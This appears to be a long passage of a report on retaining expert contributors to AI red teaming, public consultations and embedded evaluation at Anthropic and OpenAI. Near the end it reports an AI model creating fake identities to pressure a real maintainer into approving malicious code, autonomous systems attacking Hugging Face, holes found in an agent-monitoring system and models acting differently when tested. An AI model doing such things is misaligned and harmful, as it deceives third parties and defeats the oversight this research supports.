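The UK government dropped its preferred option in March 2026, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. It did not adopt option 1 either, and proposed to gather more evidence before changing the law on training. The accompanying *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* did not choose between the options or put a monetary value on any of them.

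The responses were probably not the only cause of the change. While the consultation was open, copyright became a major dispute in Parliament during debates on a data bill, and Parliament ended up requiring the government to write the report. Some AI companies disliked option 3 too, because they expected so many copyright owners to opt out that it would be of little use to them. Criticism from both sides probably made the proposal easier to drop.

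Respondents who wanted new protections are still waiting. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister in October 2026 that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take. She also asked when the government would open the consultation it had planned for that summer on digital copies of people's voices and faces (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

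### Following a point to a decision

A British respondent has a much better chance of seeing how the government responded to an argument. For each option, the government summarised what supporters and opponents had said, often naming them, and then gave its own assessment. The Creators' Rights Alliance, for example, argued that opting out large numbers of works would be "impossible" for individual artists. The government later cited uncertainty about whether opt-out technology would work as one of its reasons for dropping the idea.

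Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London made one of the rare expert points that can be followed quite closely. They suggested that reform should support the advancement of knowledge rather than "look-alike essays" and images. The government's assessment acknowledged that AI has uses other than producing "lookalike" content, and outlined an exception limited to research or the public interest. Other respondents had made similar suggestions, but Hudson and Parish's submission, one of 11,520, seems to have reached the policy text almost word for word. It may have helped that they offered a compromise when ministers needed one.

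British experts also had more than one chance to contribute. Ministers held three round tables in the summer and autumn of 2025, and DSIT then set up four technical working groups with over 50 members from the creative industries, research and AI companies. DSIT conceded that creators dominated the written responses, but in the working groups technical specialists would not be outnumbered ten to one.

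In Canada, survey respondents can find their own answers in the published data and look for the same themes in the summary, but they cannot see whether their answers had any effect. A change of policy would also be harder to detect than in Britain, because ISED asked open questions and had not stated a preferred option that it could later abandon. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the resulting strategy, "AI for All", on June 4, 2026 (Docto, 2026, *'No one asked for this'*). The ministry's later work on transparency matches what many respondents wanted, but Geist and Scassa both thought the government was already heading that way.

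Copyright is the clearest case of Canadian input that the government has so far not acted on. According to the official summary, participants called for creators' consent and fair compensation. Yet the word "copyright" does not appear in the 50-page strategy, according to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026), although the minister had promised the previous summer to address the issue.

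### Speed, reach and counting heads

The Canadian approach had advantages. It let thousands of people comment who would never be appointed to a task force. A government that takes a year to read responses may also end up answering an outdated question. In the thirteen months before the British report came out, courts in London and Munich ruled on AI and copyright, and new EU rules took effect. A rough summary is good enough if the aim is to "get a pulse" of the country's priorities, which is how Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier Canadian consultation, described the purpose of such exercises to BetaKit.

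Canada may not have needed AI to be fast. Britain's 11,520 responses, divided among 80 officials, come to 144 each. At half an hour per response, each official would need 72 hours, or about two working weeks, to read their share. Sorting the themes and checking one another's work would add time, and the officials presumably had other duties, but reading can't account for most of the nine and a half months before DSIT published its first figures. Canada's 64,600 answers were to single questions, so if each took two minutes, 80 people could have read them all in under a week.

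Governments can also fairly argue that a consultation is not a vote. People choose whether to respond, and those with the most to lose or a campaign behind them respond more often. The 81% for option 1 doesn't mean 81% of the British public, or of the experts, wanted it. A minister who found the other side's arguments better would be entitled to follow them.

But this argument makes the loss of rare points more serious. Ten people out of 11,000 don't matter in a vote, but when the purpose is to collect reasons and information, one of those ten may have noticed something that everybody else missed. A summary that keeps only the common themes discards such points, which were the reason for asking experts. Experts who read that summary can also reasonably wonder whether signing a template would have done as much as a week's work.

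In Canada, the hurry gained little. Solomon's office had meant to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, and it came out five months late. If ISED had extended the deadline to February 2, as requested in the open letter, and taken the same three months to produce its summary, it would have finished in early May, about four weeks before the launch. That is not long to work the responses into a strategy, and officials could not have known in October that there would be a delay. But by January they did know, and they could have reopened the survey when the groups that had refused to fill it in were starting to collect their own submissions.

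## What surveys and field studies show about why contributors return

In the cases so far where experts came back, other things had usually changed besides how the organiser treated them. Epoch AI raised its fees for FrontierMath in the same round in which it disclosed its funder, and OpenMedia returned to a Canadian consultation that gave it twice as long to respond. Isolating the effect of a reply takes an experiment or a very large number of contributors. Researchers have done this for customers who send ideas to companies, beginners on a programming website and Wikipedia editors, but nobody appears to have done it for AI red teamers.

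### Silence, rejection and the second attempt

Organisations that ask the public for ideas can use only a small share of them, so most people who respond get a rejection or hear nothing. In *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed* (2019), the management researchers Henning Piezunka and Linus Dahlander studied newcomers whose first idea an organisation had not chosen. They argue that an explicit rejection makes these newcomers more willing to submit another idea.

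*In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, describes data from more than 70,000 organisations. About 88% of first-time contributors got no response. They were less likely to send a second idea than those who got a bare rejection, and explaining the rejection made a second idea more likely still. Matching the contributor's writing style also helped, so a formal submission did best with a formal answer. Using the contributor's name made no difference, and neither did how closely the organisation engaged with the idea.

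A short reason therefore seems to be enough, which helps an organiser with thousands of reports to answer. If so, a form letter might work about as well as a careful reading, at least with customers. A chemist who has spent 40 hours on a report would probably be harder to satisfy.

The summary gives no effect sizes. The organisations also chose whom to answer, so they may have written mainly to people who seemed keen or capable and would have come back more often anyway. Statistical controls can remove only some of this difference.

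In 2013 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, rewrote its rejection notices to explain more. Because the wording changed for everyone at once, Sunil Wattal of Temple University and Aleksi Aaltonen of the Stevens Institute of Technology could compare new users before and after the change. Those who got the fuller notices were more likely to return, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2025.

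This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the site or its users around the same time could account for part of the difference. The notices also taught beginners how to write something the site would accept. Explanations are less useful to experienced red teamers, although learning that a company already knew about a flaw can save them from reporting it again.

A newer experiment casts doubt on the value of explaining rejections. Schaarschmidt, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Platform-Based Idea Contests*, studied 315 people in a real multi-round design contest. They compared rejections that gave reasons with non-committal and rude ones. The wording affected how people felt at first, but this wore off as they got used to rejection. Participants' behaviour stayed largely the same whichever message they received.

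This result is compatible with the finding about silence, since all three groups received a reply. It conflicts with the claim that a well-explained rejection brings back more people than a curt one. But the experiment was small, with 113 people at one stage and 87 at the next. If the 87 were evenly divided, 29 people received each kind of rejection, and a comparison of two groups that size would miss a difference of 20 percentage points more than half the time. People may also have stayed in the contest because they could still win a later round, however rudely the organisers wrote to them.

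Researchers tested how receiving a "thanks" affected Wikipedia editors. According to Nieman Lab, it made editors more likely to stay, and those who got one thanked others 43% more often. It did not increase the average time they spent editing. The researchers thought a larger sample might show an increase, but very probably of less than three minutes a week.

Organisers also need people to come back with something useful. Deichmann's *How managers can create a constant stream of useful ideas* describes a study of 1,800 ideas that employees put in company suggestion boxes over 12 years. Rejection motivated people to return with new ideas, while those whose first idea was accepted were less likely to submit another. In *What happens when you reject employees' ideas?*, he adds that later ideas from people rejected the first time were likely to be just as poor.

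Outsiders may behave differently from employees, who see the organiser every day and have other reasons to stay on good terms with it. But if the pattern holds for bounties, a company that counts only how many people return could fill its queue with weak reports while losing its best finders. INSEAD Knowledge even advises companies to leave people unanswered if they want to discourage them. The curl project still explains its rejections, although it has had more reason than most to leave people unanswered.

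### What bounty hunters complain about

Bug bounty hunters do work that is much closer to AI red teaming, and they often depend on the income. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list in their own words why they chose and left programmes and what problems they faced. A second group of 159 rated the importance of 54 factors drawn from these lists, and 24 hunters gave interviews.

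The researchers converted the ratings into scores for comparing any two factors in the same group. The chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Poor responsiveness, meaning slow or missing replies, scored 0.130 and legal threats scored 0.028, so a hunter would call poor responsiveness the bigger problem about 82% of the time (0.130 / 0.158).

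| Problem | Hunters who listed it unprompted (of 56) | Chance that poor responsiveness ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Poor responsiveness | 30 | – |
| Disappointing response, such as a lower reward than expected | 26 | 52% |
| Unclear scope | 3 | 61% |
| Stress and uncertainty | 5 | 68% |
| Boredom, or a more interesting programme | 8 | 72% |
| Managers who are difficult to work with | 23 | 75% |
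| Limits on publishing, including NDAs | 2 | 76% |
| Legal threats | 2 | 82% |

Getting no reply ranks first among bounty hunters' problems, and getting an answer they dislike ranks almost as high. People submitting an idea to a company for the first time seemed to prefer a rejection to no reply. Bad news is probably much harder for bounty hunters to take, because they lose expected income when a report is rejected or downgraded. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's assessment of a bug.

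Four hunters said they wanted frequent updates when a payment was late, and one called delays "acceptable, as long as they are giving updates". Akgul and colleagues recommend such updates as a cheaper way to reduce uncertainty when a programme can't hire more staff.

Organisers can also lose information through bad communication while hunters are still taking part. Two interviewees said they might keep a potential bug to themselves to avoid an argument about whether it was in scope. Another said that frustration with programmes made exploiting bugs more attractive.

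Among the benefits of bounty hunting, money scored highest at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Reputation scored 0.048, so a hunter would value money more than reputation about 80% of the time. This supports the approach of OpenAI's loyalty scheme, which pays returning researchers in cash. The importance of learning is less encouraging for confidential red teaming, because eighteen interviewees mentioned studying flaws that others had published, which testers can't do when everyone's findings are under an NDA.

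The first group's reasons for leaving programmes overlapped so much with their general complaints that the researchers merged the two lists. This suggests that hunters leave over the things that annoy them most. But the published ranking covers complaints in general, mostly from people who were still hunting, and nobody followed them to see who stopped.

Sixteen interviewees considered bounties without a safe harbour risky, and six would not work on one at all. Legal threats may have ranked so low because people who avoid risky programmes seldom receive them, and anyone put off entirely by the risk would not have been in the sample. The first answers also date from 2019, years before maintainers had to deal with large numbers of AI-written reports.

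### Being heard without any influence

A third of OECD countries give direct feedback to the people they consult. The crowdsourcing studies suggest that the rest should too, but a reply could backfire if it made clear that the decision was never open. People who give their views and then see that doing so changed nothing can end up angrier than people who were never consulted, which psychologists who study fair procedures call the frustration effect.

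The Canadian human rights experts who had "had enough" of consultations fit this description. So does Reporters Without Borders, which left the drafting of the EU code after the chairs had explained their decisions in writing. WITNESS had similar complaints but came back, so frustration does not always drive people away.

The studies of rejected ideas and questions can't be used to test for the frustration effect, because everyone in them had a chance to contribute. A test would need to compare them with similar people who never had that chance. The stakes in these studies were also low. A customer whose idea a supermarket turns down has lost an evening's work, while a human rights group may believe that people will suffer if the government ignores its advice. Most of the evidence in favour of feedback therefore comes from settings where frustration is least likely.

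### What red teamers report

Most of the people in studies of AI red teaming are not outside experts. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Two worked for outside testing firms, and one was a crisis-management expert who tested a chatbot for a government project. Five were university researchers, and whether they count as outsiders depends on who asked for the work. The other nine tested systems as employees or interns, or managed such testing.

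The two testers from outside firms gave the bluntest accounts of organisational resistance. One said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other's team broke into a weather prediction system and produced fake disaster reports. Managers first thought the fakes might be good publicity, then became furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw. More feedback would hardly have helped either tester, since both already knew what their superiors thought of the findings.

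Red teamers also tended to be junior and outnumbered. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Management can easily overrule people in this position, who may have learned not to press their concerns.

Organisers can also waste an expert's knowledge without driving them away. The crisis-management specialist received a list of four or five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Someone with much less experience could probably have done most of this work.

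Ren and colleagues list stress and harmful content among their interview topics, but not leaving, though departures still came up. A tester at an e-commerce company said the man who recommended her for the job had since resigned. He had told her that looking at AI-generated pornography affected his sex life. Male colleagues who objected to such work were moved or left, and managers gave more of it to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is a second-hand account from one company, but it describes distress as a reason for leaving more directly than anything else in these studies.

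Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, studied distress in a group that included red teamers, content moderators and people who label training data. They surveyed 67 workers in the summer of 2023, including nine red teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red teamers. More than three quarters of those surveyed were full-time employees, and nearly all the rest were full-time contractors. The main topics were the work, its effects and how people coped, and did not include leaving.

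Some red teamers felt worse about themselves the better they got at making a model produce harmful text. One had studied white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked. Another found it easier to use a prepared list of prompts, because someone else had come up with them. The red teamers typically dealt with such material for 15 hours a week, compared with 30 to 40 hours for most people in the full sample.

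Everyone in the survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", the outside firms that companies hire. If this is common, outside testers may see the same disturbing material as employees but get less help.

Workers also wanted to know whether their efforts had done any good. Some tried to find out how many children they had helped to save or how an investigation had ended, but the information was often too sensitive to share. The researchers later checked their findings in workshops with 14 workers. Participants agreed most strongly with six of the 11 problems, including the lack of "closure" about the good their work had done. Moral injury, the harm people suffer from acting against their own values, was among the three problems they agreed with least.

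Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that feedback matters in safety work, and they recommend it partly as a way to retain staff. For example, they suggest a weekly newsletter on what a team or individual has contributed. But only one of their workshop participants identified as an AI tester, and they did not measure whether hearing about results made people stay.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) considers how insecure contracts and NDAs add to red teamers' distress. It draws on research about actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, not on interviews with red teamers. Red teamers hired for a single project often have no health insurance through the organiser, and they could lose their next contract if they complain in public. Research on moderators linked talking to colleagues with lower distress, but found no significant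 benefit from using mental health services. An NDA could therefore keep red teamers from getting the support most likely to help them.

Pendse and colleagues point out that an NDA may cover the flaws a tester finds but not how the tester feels about the work, so red teamers from different companies might be able to meet and discuss that. They also propose an organisation modelled on the American actors' union, which could negotiate health insurance for people who move between projects, and recommend telling testers which safety features resulted from their work. These suggestions are sensible, but the case for them depends on how similar red teaming is to acting. One difference is that a red teamer may never hear about the work again, whereas an actor who plays a murderer gets reviews and applause.

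An early study by the AI company Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), gives a much more positive picture. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its models between November 2021 and June 2022. These workers were outsiders, though Anthropic did not know what expertise they had. They chose their own topics, and most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. After each set, they could stop or do another.

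"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" reports that about 50 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or roughly 620 each, against about 28 each for everyone else. The crowdworkers all had much the same task and pay, so task and pay don't explain why a few carried on for so long. Some may have enjoyed the work more or needed the money more, and others may have found better-paid work elsewhere.

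Participants who answered Anthropic's well-being survey mostly enjoyed the work, and one wrote, "Happy to do more of these". But the 49 responses came from a pool of only 15 people. At first Anthropic sent the survey after every ten tasks, so anyone who found the work upsetting and stopped after two tasks would not have received it.

Anthropic published the attacks with an anonymous number for each person, so readers can count how many tasks each person completed, including those who stopped almost at once. This is more than any company has published about its expert testers. But the data don't include dates or reasons for stopping, so readers can't tell who returned after a break or why the others didn't.

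### How much feedback can explain

A reply probably brings back some first-time contributors who would otherwise have given up, and including a brief reason may bring back a few more. The effect on experienced experts could easily be smaller. They already know how to write a good report, their time is worth more, and many have dealt with enough organisers to tell a polite answer from a change of policy. Bounty hunters rank getting no response as their worst problem, but they also want to earn money and learn something.

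Feedback also can't bring back people the organiser hasn't invited back, or who can no longer bear looking at violent images. A lack of feedback is therefore unlikely to explain most departures from AI red teaming, though it may be one of the cheapest causes to fix.

A randomised trial could show how much it matters. Several AI companies would need to take part, and it could run as follows:

1. Each company finishes testing a model and records what it will do about every report. Only then does an independent researcher divide the testers into two groups at random, so that staff can't treat one group's reports more generously.
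2. One group gets a sentence or two on each report within a month, saying what the company did and why. The other gets an acknowledgement and receives the same feedback after the trial.
3. Half of each group, also chosen at random, gets to decide part of what the next round will test. Comparing these people with the rest separates the effect of influence from that of feedback.
4. Three months later the company invites everyone to the next round on identical terms, including people whose reports were poor.
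5. The researcher counts how many of those invited do some work. Graders who don't know the groups judge the quality of the findings, and people who decline answer a short questionnaire about workload, pay, NDAs and distress.

Suppose half the testers who get no feedback return. To detect a rise to 60% among those who do get feedback, the trial would need about 390 people in each group, using the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). A single red team of 100 could reliably detect only a rise of about 26 percentage points or more, so companies would have to pool their testers or use a large public contest such as Gray Swan's.

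Some testers would compare notes in shared chat channels, and those who had received no feedback would soon notice that others had. The researcher could assign whole teams to one group or the other, but this would take even more participants. Companies might also worry that feedback would reveal how their defences work. They could limit this risk by using a few standard answers, such as "added to our automated tests" or "we already knew about this".

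The feedback would have to be true, even when the company had done nothing with a report. Each company records its decisions before the researcher forms the groups, so the trial could also examine people whose reports had all been rejected. Only some of them would know this when the next invitation arrived. If those who knew were less likely to return than the others, that would be good evidence that feedback can drive experts away when it shows them that they had no influence.

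## What the cases share, and what they mean for oversight capacity

Until somebody runs such a trial, the closest substitute is to compare the seven cases and see how well the six explanations fit them. "Unknown" in the table means nobody appears to have published the answer.

| Case | Who ended it | Feedback | Did the input change anything? | Pay | Legal limits | Workload | Evidence of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
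| OpenAI's GPT-4 red team | OpenAI removed one tester; unknown for most | Little, by that tester's account | Yes, OpenAI blocked some dangerous answers | About $100 an hour | NDA | 10–40 hours for most | 2 of 41 named testers reappeared for GPT-4o |
| Arlington exercise | It finished as planned | Talks on site, but no published report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Two days | Unknown |
| Flaw reports to AI companies | Mostly unknown; some account bans | Varies by company | Some fixes | From nothing to $172,000 | Bans, possible lawsuits, NDAs | A separate form for each company | Unknown |
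| curl | curl closed its bounty | Fast, with reasons | Yes, curl fixed real flaws | About $1,150 per confirmed flaw, then nothing | Bans for slop | Heavy for the maintainers | More reports than before; returning reporters unknown |
| EU code of practice | Reporters Without Borders left; others stayed | Written notes in the third draft | Partly | None | None reported | Three drafts in four months | WITNESS commented on the next code |
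| FrontierMath | Nobody is known to have left | Many learned of the funder only afterwards | Yes, the problems became a benchmark | $300–$1,000, later reportedly $7,500 a problem | NDA | 20–30 hours for one author | Tier 4 filled up; returning authors unknown |
| Canadian and British consultations | Over 160 signatories refused in Canada | A summary in Canada, a detailed assessment in Britain | Unclear in Canada, probably in Britain | None | None reported | 30 days in Canada, ten weeks in Britain | OpenMedia returned in Canada; unknown in Britain |

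### Six explanations against seven cases

Experts openly chose to leave or stay away in only two of the seven cases, the EU code and the Canadian consultation. Lack of influence explains both fairly well. Reporters Without Borders complained that nobody had listened to it, and the Canadian signatories thought the government had already decided.

But campaign groups are also the contributors most likely to leave publicly, because public protest is part of their work. A red teamer under an NDA has little to gain from protesting publicly. The cases therefore probably overstate how often contributors leave because they lack influence. Some contributors in these cases, such as WITNESS and Nathan Labenz, were not driven away by a lack of influence.

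Labenz stayed despite getting very little feedback, and Reporters Without Borders left after getting some, so neither case fits the feedback explanation. These cases aren't enough to reject it, though, because people who get no reply probably stop contributing without saying so, and case studies rarely include them. The large studies of customers and beginners could count people who left silently, so they deserve more weight on this question than the seven cases.

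curl is an awkward case for anyone who thinks that pay is decisive, because it got more reports after it stopped paying. So is FrontierMath, where a symposium attracted mathematicians who had ignored offers of money. Nobody who refused to take part in the Canadian consultation complained about pay, but they had never expected any. Money may have more effect on which work people choose, such as OpenAI's security bounty over its less generous safety bounty.

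Fear of legal trouble fits only the case of researchers reporting flaws to AI companies, where some chose milder attacks to avoid a ban. NDAs look like a weaker deterrent, since members of OpenAI's network work under them and 25 of the GPT-4o testers still returned to test deep research. Testers accept an NDA in advance, whereas someone probing a chatbot uninvited can't predict whether the company will close their account.

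None of the seven cases provides evidence that experts left because of distress. That is only weak evidence against distress as a reason, because most of the cases involved nothing disturbing, and people may not want to tell a journalist that the work made them ill.

Overload played a part in Canada, where some human rights experts had no time to respond. It explains less about the EU code than the complaints suggest, since written submissions fell by only 5% between the first and second drafts. At curl, the maintainers were overloaded and closed the inbox for a month. The six explanations don't include exhaustion among organisers, which can also stop contributions.

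Organisers' choices may well have ended more experts' involvement than any of the six. OpenAI removed Labenz and perhaps never contacted most of his colleagues again. curl closed its bounty, and the organisers of the Arlington exercise invited only people from the top of the scoreboard. A company that wants to know why its experts have gone could start by checking which of them it had kept inviting.

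### A pool of 100 experts

Suppose 100 experts test a company's models, and 70% of the participants in each round (an invented figure) return for the next. Then 70 of the original experts would take part in the second round, 49 in the third and 34 in the fourth. If 80% returned each time, 51 would take part in the fourth round, and if 90% did, 73 would.

The company can hide this loss, even from itself, by recruiting 30 new people each round to keep the total at 100 testers. But by the fourth round, 30 of them will never have tested its models before, and another 21 will have done so only once.

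Newcomers can learn some of what earlier testers knew from automated tests built from past prompts. But they never saw how an early version behaved without its safeguards, and they don't know what staff said last year about fixing that behaviour. Labenz could follow OpenAI's progress on one flaw because he kept rerunning his old prompt.

Recruiting also won't automatically restore lost expertise. Suppose only two of the 100 testers speak Farsi, and everyone is equally likely to leave. The chance that both have left after three rounds is 43%. The company can recruit another Farsi speaker, but it first has to notice the gap without the two people who would have noticed it.

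Willingness to object is even harder to replace. Suppose 20 of the 100 experts tend to ask uncomfortable questions, and that 50% of them return each round, compared with 75% of everyone else. Overall retention in the first round is still 70%. After three rounds, two or three objectors and about 34 others remain. The objectors' share has fallen from 20% to about 7%, but the total is 36, compared with 34 if everyone had returned at a rate of 70%, so anyone watching only the total would think things had gone slightly better.

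Experts who object may be less likely to return than those who don't, because organisers may drop them, as OpenAI dropped Labenz, or they may quit. To fully replace them, a programme would need recruits who are just as willing to object, but recruits who hope to be invited back have a reason to keep quiet.

### Outsiders with a desk inside the company

Some AI companies have begun giving a few professional evaluators much deeper access than any volunteer gets. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

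Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to METR, the nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks.

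OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in analysing what happens inside them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their pilots in some detail.

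| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
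| Redaction | Preset categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
| Can the assessor say that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These terms are far better than an ordinary red teamer gets. OpenAI wouldn't tell Labenz its conditions for releasing GPT-4, whereas Apollo will see training records and can talk to some of the researchers. The contracts that OpenAI excerpted in 2025 generally required its written approval before an assessor published anything, but Transluce has editorial control of its own report, apart from the limits in the table, and will also publish which access requests OpenAI turned down. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it can complain to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Labenz could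 not do.

OpenAI's terms are still much narrower than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) point out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can continue, which may well deter employees from raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

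Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, thinks the assessors are well chosen and the work is valuable, but that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

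The other two assessors have different roles. METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair.

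The right to disclose redactions has already proved useful. On November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than the preset categories in its October announcement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers how much they are taking on trust, although they can't check the conclusions themselves. The public knows much less about what is missing from Arlington.

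### Government institutes and automated attackers

Government institutes are another kind of professional outsider. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists the American and British AI safety institutes among the organisations that tested its o3 model before release, and it gave outside assessors early versions as well as the final candidates. Institutes are more independent than contractors because they do not need an AI company's money. But OpenAI chose to grant this access, and the unpublished Arlington report suggests that political pressure can silence a public agency too.

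Official testing can also go wrong. During a test by the British institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but the test, which was meant to replace some of the work of outside experts, involved someone who had never agreed to take part.

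Automated red teaming can replace much of the human effort of trying thousands of variations on a known attack. It is much less useful for deciding which results matter, as curl's maintainers found with Anthropic's scanner. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a related problem at a conference in October. An AI agent is a model plus the software around it, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A tester who automates attacks on the model alone may therefore miss what the complete agent can do.

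Unlike a human tester, an automated attacker also can't resign, talk to a newspaper or ask a company why last month's flaw is still there. If a company runs the attacker itself, the same staff who would have read a tester's report see any failures it finds, and nobody outside the company learns of them unless those staff choose to publish.

### The case for a few professionals

The best argument for relying on fewer people is that most of what outsiders now need to know is inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. And models may recognise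 a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that the attack on Hugging Face arose from problems much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

If Apollo is right, the size of a volunteer pool matters little for these risks, because people testing a released chatbot can't inspect the training run that produced it. Apollo would benefit from more embedded work, so it is hardly neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on its good faith.

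METR's work at Anthropic shows that access can reveal information no prompt could have uncovered. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR was allowed to read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

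Professionals can also use their time more efficiently. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny, or about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. Fifty GPT-4 testers at 10 to 40 hours each would have put in 500 to 2,000 hours. The totals are similar, but METR's staff could spend weeks learning how Anthropic's data worked and interview about fifteen people there. A volunteer with 20 hours may spend the first five learning to write good prompts.

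A few professionals are also harder to ignore, because they know whom to contact if nobody replies. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the live system, though METR has not verified this. A small team with regular meetings is probably better at getting a company to act on a problem than 2,000 participants at a convention.

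### Dependence, narrow expertise and lost public voice

The weak point of this arrangement is that the company can end it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with bank examiners also fails, because a bank can't tell its government examiner to leave.

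A flat no goes too far, though. METR took no payment for its assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it openly criticised the redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable. A captured evaluator would be inclined to leave out both the criticism and the disclosure. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and readers cannot know what another evaluator in the same position might leave out.

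Small teams are also more vulnerable to departures. If METR's six people at Anthropic stayed at the same 70% rate as the imaginary pool, only about two would remain after three rounds. The company they are examining may hire them away. One member of the team behind METR's assessment turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which is sensible because AI companies can outbid almost any nonprofit.

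Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public money would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't guarantee evaluators access unless the law also required it.

Narrow expertise is a separate objection that more independence would not address. All four of OpenAI's assessors work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Those are good subjects for them, but someone who can read a training log doesn't necessarily know what a human trafficker would ask or which Farsi stereotype is offensive. OpenAI seems to accept this in its other testing. To learn how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help a novice with biology, it asked a panel of specialists to try their own scenarios and score the answers.

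The case for a few professional auditors is weaker if AI auditing lacks settled methods like those in accounting, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Nobody has an established way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a good score on a company's alignment test may only mean that the model has learned to do well on the test. She worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science and wants the evidence made public, so that standards don't rest on the judgment of people whose reasoning others can't see.

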